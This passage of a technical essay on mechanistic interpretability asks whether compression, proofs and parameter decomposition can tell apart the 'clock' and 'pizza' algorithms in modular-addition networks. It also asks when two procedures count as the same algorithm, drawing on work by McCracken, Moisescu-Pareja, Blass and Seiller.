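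A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an account, since the proof would have failed if the weights didn't behave roughly as described. But Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is not strong evidence against one, because whoever translates the informal explanation into a proof may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions. The account based on families got 0% on every network, but it was incomplete rather than false, since the neurons in all of them did have the property it describes.

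### When the right algorithm is not on the list

The tests so far compare explanations that people had already worked out. Zhong and colleagues had to discover the pizza algorithm before anyone could write down its formula, and they found it by examining gradients and logits, not by using compression. Compression can rank a list of candidate explanations, but it ranks them even if all of them are wrong.

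Suppose a network uses some third algorithm, and the clock formula explains 30% of its logits' variance while the pizza formula explains 20%. The clock formula saves about 0.1 bits per logit over the pizza formula, or nearly 20,000 bits in total, so its lead looks decisive even though it leaves 70% of the variance unexplained. This could happen in practice, since about two thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks had no clean circles and may not have used either algorithm. We should therefore report how much variance the winning formula leaves unexplained, as well as its lead.

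Even a large remainder can be hard to interpret. In Sager and colleagues' networks, the clock waves left 43% of the variance unexplained after ordinary training and 58% after training with equal credit, yet the fitted waves alone were enough to get every held-out sum right. In the ordinary networks, the remainders from differently initialised runs correlated at only 0.235, so there is little sign of a shared second computation. But each network could have its own extra computation, or the remainder could be noise that never affects an answer.

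Two candidate algorithms can also tie. A network that multiplies with attention and one that computes the same product with ReLU neurons can produce identical logits, and any code for the logits then gives both the same length. A proof that works through the weights step by step is more likely to distinguish them, because the accounts of the two algorithms differ on what the intermediate layers compute. Even then, one account may score better just because someone found a cleverer proof for it.

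### Decomposing the weights without a candidate

Parameter decomposition methods are meant to work without a list. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into components without anyone specifying beforehand what they do, and aims to minimise the total complexity, in bits, of the components that the network uses on any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the two central requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, and each input should need as few of them as possible. It uses a different test for which components an input needs.

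These methods can recover a known algorithm. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied an extended version to a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences by finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copying the symbol that followed it. The decomposition recovered the two expected steps.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each a column multiplied by a row. A second network predicts which pieces matter for a given input. During training, they search for the most harmful way to remove the pieces predicted not to matter, fully or partly, and adjust the decomposition so that even this removal does little damage.

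There seems to be no published decomposition of a clock or pizza network. Decomposing one would be a good test because the right answer is largely known. According to the formulas, a circle in a pizza network contributes almost nothing when the two inputs lie opposite each other on it, so the pieces that serve this circle should be unnecessary for those pairs. In a clock network, each circle contributes equally to every sum. If the set of necessary pieces changed with a − b, that would point to a pizza network, even if nobody had supplied the formula.

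A person would still have to work out the algorithm from a decomposition, which lists only the parts and the inputs that need them. The number of parts also depends on the settings. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* describes a method with a setting that controls how finely the network is divided, and at one extreme all the parts merge back into the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues also report that their decomposition is not yet fully reliable. They searched for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal would harm the model. After 20 steps of searching, the removals changed the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. After 320 steps the change was 40.2, so some of these pieces matter a great deal in combination.

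They also raise a more basic problem. Their method shortens the description of the weights that the network uses on an input, but an explanation needs a short description of the computation those weights perform. They call the first description a proxy for the second, and say that nobody yet has a principled, general way to measure how simple a piece's computation is. In a pizza network, for example, the method might split the neurons that double an angle into dozens of pieces, even though they all follow a single rule.

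## Are the clock and the pizza two algorithms or one?

The clock and the pizza are one algorithm if an algorithm is a general recipe for adding on circles, and two if it must also specify how the network gets from two angles to their sum. There is also a factual dispute about whether the networks that researchers call clocks multiply their inputs as the clock algorithm requires.

Whether clock and pizza networks run one algorithm or two affects how we should interpret a compression experiment. If they turned out to be equally compressible, that would be a failure to distinguish them if they run two algorithms, but the correct result if they run one. Looking for a difference would then be like trying to find two algorithms in two students' mergesort programs.

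### The case for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two algorithms by the nonlinear operation in the middle. The clock multiplies its inputs, while the pizza needs only absolute values. The differences in gradients, logits and failures on opposite numbers all follow from this one. They are less reliable than the operation itself for telling the algorithms apart, because the correcting waves that Yip and colleagues found can make a pizza's logits look like a clock's.

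The pizza label also covers more than one procedure. After averaging the two points, a network could skip the doubling step and compare the midpoint directly with each answer's slice, which gives the logit

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · |cos(w(a + b − c)/2)|.

Zhong and colleagues mention this as another way to find the slice, though they say it is uncommon in trained networks and gives a different pattern of logits. So even counting the clock and the pizza as two algorithms means ignoring some differences between procedures.

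### A recipe based on remainders

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all implement one abstract algorithm, which the paper calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The original theorem lets us replace addition modulo a large number with additions modulo smaller ones. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5 instead. The remainders modulo 3 are 2 and 2, which add up to 1. The remainders modulo 5 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The numbers below 15 with remainder 1 modulo 3 form a coset, {1, 4, 7, 10, 13}, and those with remainder 4 modulo 5 form another, {4, 9, 14}. The answer is 4, the only number in both cosets.

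This method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore use approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbours on one of the network's circles. For addition modulo 7, the numbers are in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 on the circle with frequency 1 and 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 on the circle with frequency 2. The answer to 3 + 5 is 1. The run centred on 1 is 0, 1, 2 on the first circle and 4, 1, 5 on the second, so 1 is the only number in both runs.

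A network adds waves that peak at the answer, which has the same effect as comparing sets. With these two circles, an ideal clock gives the answer 1 a score of 2 and every other answer at most 0.40.

Part of the evidence comes from relabelling. On the frequency-17 circle modulo 59, neighbouring numbers differ by 7, so the order is 0, 7, 14 and so on. If we relabel these numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, the activation of a neuron that uses this circle rises and falls once, like that of a neuron with frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues did this with b fixed at 5 for one neuron each from a pizza, a clock and a network without attention, and got nearly the same curve for all three.

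That comparison can't settle the question, because the clock's cos(w(a + b)) is also a single wave in a when b is fixed. The fits over all pairs are stronger evidence, because they show that most first-layer neurons' inputs closely matched a wave in a plus a wave in b, with no product of the two. Across many training settings, the researchers could replace first-layer neurons with these fitted waves without reducing accuracy. In deeper transformers, later layers also required waves in a + b.

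The account also predicts how many circles a network needs. If the network picks m frequencies at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer leads every other answer by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five circles are enough at n = 59, seven at 590 and nine at 5,900. The number needed grows as O(log n), which means at most in proportion to the logarithm of n. The numbers of circles in trained clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all followed logarithmic curves closely.

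However, the proof assumes the clock's logits, which lack the factor that weakens the pizza's scores, so only the experiments support the prediction for pizzas. Equal growth is also weak evidence for a single algorithm, since mergesort and quicksort are different algorithms whose average running times both grow as n log n.

McCracken and colleagues don't claim that the details are the same. They compare their recipe to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network of linked points that programmers can implement with different data structures. They write that the features can come from "very different pizza or clock circuits". Their result therefore supports a shared recipe but leaves open whether the parts that carry it out are alike.

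### Discs in both kinds of network

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a stronger claim, based on the shapes that groups of neurons trace out. They take all the first-layer neurons that use one circle and look at the neurons' inputs for every pair (a, b). If each neuron adds two waves with the same shift φ, its input is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

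The brackets contain the coordinates of the two points' sum, which is twice their midpoint. Every neuron in the group combines the same two coordinates, so together the neurons trace out the pizza's disc.

If the shifts for a and b differ, the neurons instead mix the four numbers cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These trace a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one angle for a and the other for b.

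They prove that, under certain conditions on the shifts, these are the only two possible shapes, so the clock's circle, where all pairs with the same sum share one point, is impossible. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But the theorem assumes that each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b, which already excludes the clock's product. The conclusion therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that real neurons behave this way.

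For Zhong and colleagues' published networks, that evidence is good. In both the clock and the pizza, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the group of neurons Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined.

They also trained many networks of four kinds. (The main text gives 703 networks in total, while the appendix gives 703 of each kind.) Two kinds were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two were multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons. One added the embeddings of a and b before the first layer, and the other placed them side by side.

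For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. They used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the distributions of these pairs, and also those of Zhong and colleagues' two measurements. The discrepancy is 0 when two distributions are identical, and higher when they are easier to tell apart.

| Groups compared | Most activating pairs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
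|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and added inputs | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Ordinary attention and added inputs | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Constant attention and separate inputs | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and separate inputs | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The two kinds of transformer are more like each other than like either kind of perceptron on all three measures. But gradient symmetricity still separates the two transformers, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label 0.775 a "very strong difference" in their table. This doesn't fit their conclusion that the transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics".

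The comparison also groups transformers by attention rate rather than by algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that a network with ordinary attention can learn the pizza, so the ordinary-attention group may include some pizzas. That would make the two groups look more alike than a group of only clocks and a group of only pizzas would.

A further test used Betti numbers, which count the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. They are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 100 networks of each kind at each depth from one to three layers. The first layer was mostly a disc in both transformers and in the perceptron with added inputs, but a torus in the perceptron with separate inputs. Later layers were discs or circles. The test is coarse, since a straight line has the same Betti numbers as a disc.

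A clock network can have the pizza's disc but different gradients, perhaps because its attention contributes a small product that matters more than its share of the variation suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also respond to waves in a + b, and describe the attention as a weak nonlinearity. Gradients also measure responses to small changes in the embeddings that don't correspond to any actual number, so they can differ even when the recorded activity looks the same.

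We could test this by fixing a clock network's attention weights at their averages over all inputs. If the network still added correctly, multiplication by attention would be unnecessary and "clock" would be a misleading label. If accuracy fell sharply, the disc would be only part of the explanation.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues make a more moderate version of the claim in a workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They say that both kinds of transformer contain pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. On this view, the clock and the pizza describe different stages of one computation.

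### Networks that keep the inputs separate

The perceptron with separate inputs is the hardest case both for the view that the clock and the pizza are two algorithms and for the view that they are one. It has no attention to multiply with, but its logits, like a clock's, barely depend on the distance between a and b.

On the twelve-number circle, a = 10 and b = 4 lie opposite each other, at 300° and 120°. A neuron that peaks at the same angle for both inputs gets a total input of zero from this pair, whatever that angle is, because the two waves cancel. A neuron that peaks at 300° for a and at 120° for b gets 1 + 1 = 2, the highest possible input. A layer whose neurons have many such combinations of peak angles can therefore add opposite numbers without any special correction.

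Researchers disagree about how to classify these networks. Their logits match the clock, but their operations are closer to the pizza because they pass sums of waves through ReLU neurons. Their first-layer shape is a torus, which fits neither description. Sager and colleagues conclude that the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which also receive a and b separately, don't run the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that their own separate-input networks use the same map from a torus to a circle as both transformers.

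That map is the clock's pair of trigonometric identities for adding two angles. Any network that adds correctly by combining angles has to approximate it, so sharing the map shows little more than that the networks compute the same function on circles. The algorithm is how a network breaks the map into steps, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves say that the architectures use "different intermediate representations".

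They also point out that the disc is a projection of the torus. But a projection can lose information. The six opposite pairs on the twelve-number circle have six different sums and are separate points on the torus, but they all land at the centre of the disc.

The unification therefore shows that one abstract description covers all these networks, but not that they take the same steps. It does weaken the particular distinction Zhong and colleagues drew. The difference between adding the inputs and keeping them separate looks clearer than the difference between constant and ordinary attention.

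That clearer difference would change the compressed size under low-rank factorisation, but not the compression ratio. With four circles, 128-number embeddings and 1,024 neurons, an ideal network with added inputs needs 8 × (128 + 1,024) = 9,216 numbers for its first layer. With separate inputs, the layer has two such matrices and needs 18,432. The original size also doubles, so both ratios are 14.2. However, the difference in compressed size might reflect only the extra matrix.

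Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these criticisms. Some later work keeps the distinction without defending it. For example, *Grokking Can Be Steered* cites Zhong and colleagues' paper as evidence that changing the architecture, training settings or random seed can produce a different algorithm.

### When do two procedures count as one?

General theories of algorithms explain why both sides can be partly right. Behavioural equivalence, a very strict standard, requires two programs to have the same possible states, the same starting states and the same next state after each step. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich show that even this standard depends on what counts as a step.

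One example is a decision tree with 63 yes-or-no entries. One program follows a path through the tree and looks up six entries. Another looks up all 63 and compares them with a list of 2⁶³ cases. If each program does all this in a single step, the two are behaviourally equivalent. To distinguish them, we have to describe the programs in enough detail to include the individual lookups.

With networks too, we have to choose what counts as a step and what to record. If running the whole network is one step, and we record only the inputs and predicted answers, every network that adds correctly runs the same algorithm. If each layer is a step and we record every neuron's output, even two pizza networks with different random seeds run different algorithms.

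Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on which operations we treat as basic. Blass and his co-authors describe a simple machine that writes the number 5 as five strokes. The natural way for it to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the division and subtraction versions of Euclid's algorithm become the same program. Similarly, if we treat only weighted sums and ReLU as basic, a network has to build multiplication from the same parts as absolute values, and the clock and pizza look more alike. If we also treat attention as a basic way to multiply, they look clearly different again.

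*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are records of the steps a program takes. If a trace includes every activation, this definition is also too fine for our purpose, because two pizzas that use different circles have different traces.

A network could also move gradually from a pizza's disc towards a torus, with no obvious point at which the algorithm changes. If a neuron's preferred angles for a and b differ by δ, the strongest input it can receive from an opposite pair is sin(δ/2) times its overall maximum. This share rises smoothly with δ, from 0 at 0° to 9% at 10°, 71% at 90° and 100% at 180°.

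A distance between programs might avoid the need for such a point. In *A metric on programs computing the same function*, Doubrovinski (2025) considers chains of rewriting rules that turn one program into another. Each rule must preserve the function of every program it could be applied to. The distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the simplest chain.

This condition is meant to block an obvious trick, in which we write the second program into an unused part of the first, one character at a time, then flip a switch to run it. Each edit is simple, but in general no rule can check that the two programs compute the same function before it flips the switch.

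Addition modulo 59, however, has only 3,481 possible inputs, so a short rule can run both networks on all of them and flip the switch only if their outputs agree. The distance between any two networks that add correctly is therefore at most a small constant, even if one is a clock and the other stores a table. Doubrovinski's distance is useful for studying programs in general, but it can't show whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms.

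In the framework of Seiller's *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), a program can implement more than one algorithm. An algorithm is a diagram of steps that can leave open how to carry out each one. Every program that implements the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse isn't true, because a program could find the remainder in another way. The two versions therefore overlap but are not identical.

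This seems the best way to describe the clock and the pizza. The general recipe is to place a and b on circles, find the angle of their sum, and score the answers, but it doesn't specify how to find the angle. The clock uses multiplication and the pizza uses averaging and doubling, so a network can implement both the general recipe and one of its specific versions. Trained networks do this only approximately, though, and Seiller leaves implementation with a margin of error to future work.

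Seiller also suggests that an informative algorithm should be a succinct description of the program. For a program of size n, the algorithm should have size at most f(n), where f(n)/n tends to zero as n grows. A complete list of a network's operations and weights formally counts as an algorithm, but it isn't succinct and explains little. Seiller shows that the proportion of programs with succinct algorithms tends to zero as programs get larger.

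We can't use succinctness to choose a level of description, because the general recipe, the clock and the pizza each fit in a few lines, while the weights of a network like Model A take about 6.8 million bits. A short description also isn't necessarily an algorithm in this sense. A training script can reproduce the weights exactly without describing the steps the network uses to add.

### What each standard asks compressibility to detect

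The choice of standard determines what a successful compression test would have to do.

| What two networks must share to run the same algorithm | Clock and pizza | Two pizzas with different circles | What compressibility must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted answers | Same | Same | Nothing, if the function is fixed |
| The general recipe | Same | Same | Adding on circles, as opposed to storing a table, for example |
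| The way they combine angles | Different | Same | A difference in the middle step |
| Every intermediate value | Different | Different | Each individual network |

Compressibility has a good chance of distinguishing algorithms under the second standard, where the task is to tell a rule from a table. Its chance is much poorer under the third, because variation between networks can hide a difference in the middle step. Lossy compression is unsuitable under the fourth because it is designed to discard differences that hardly affect the loss.

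Lossy compression can change which algorithm a network runs. If we prune all of a clock network's query and key weights, every symbol gets equal attention and the network can no longer use attention to multiply. If the loss stays within the tolerance, the compressed network might well be running the pizza algorithm. We would then be comparing two pizza networks, and similar compressed sizes would be little evidence of whether the original networks ran different algorithms.
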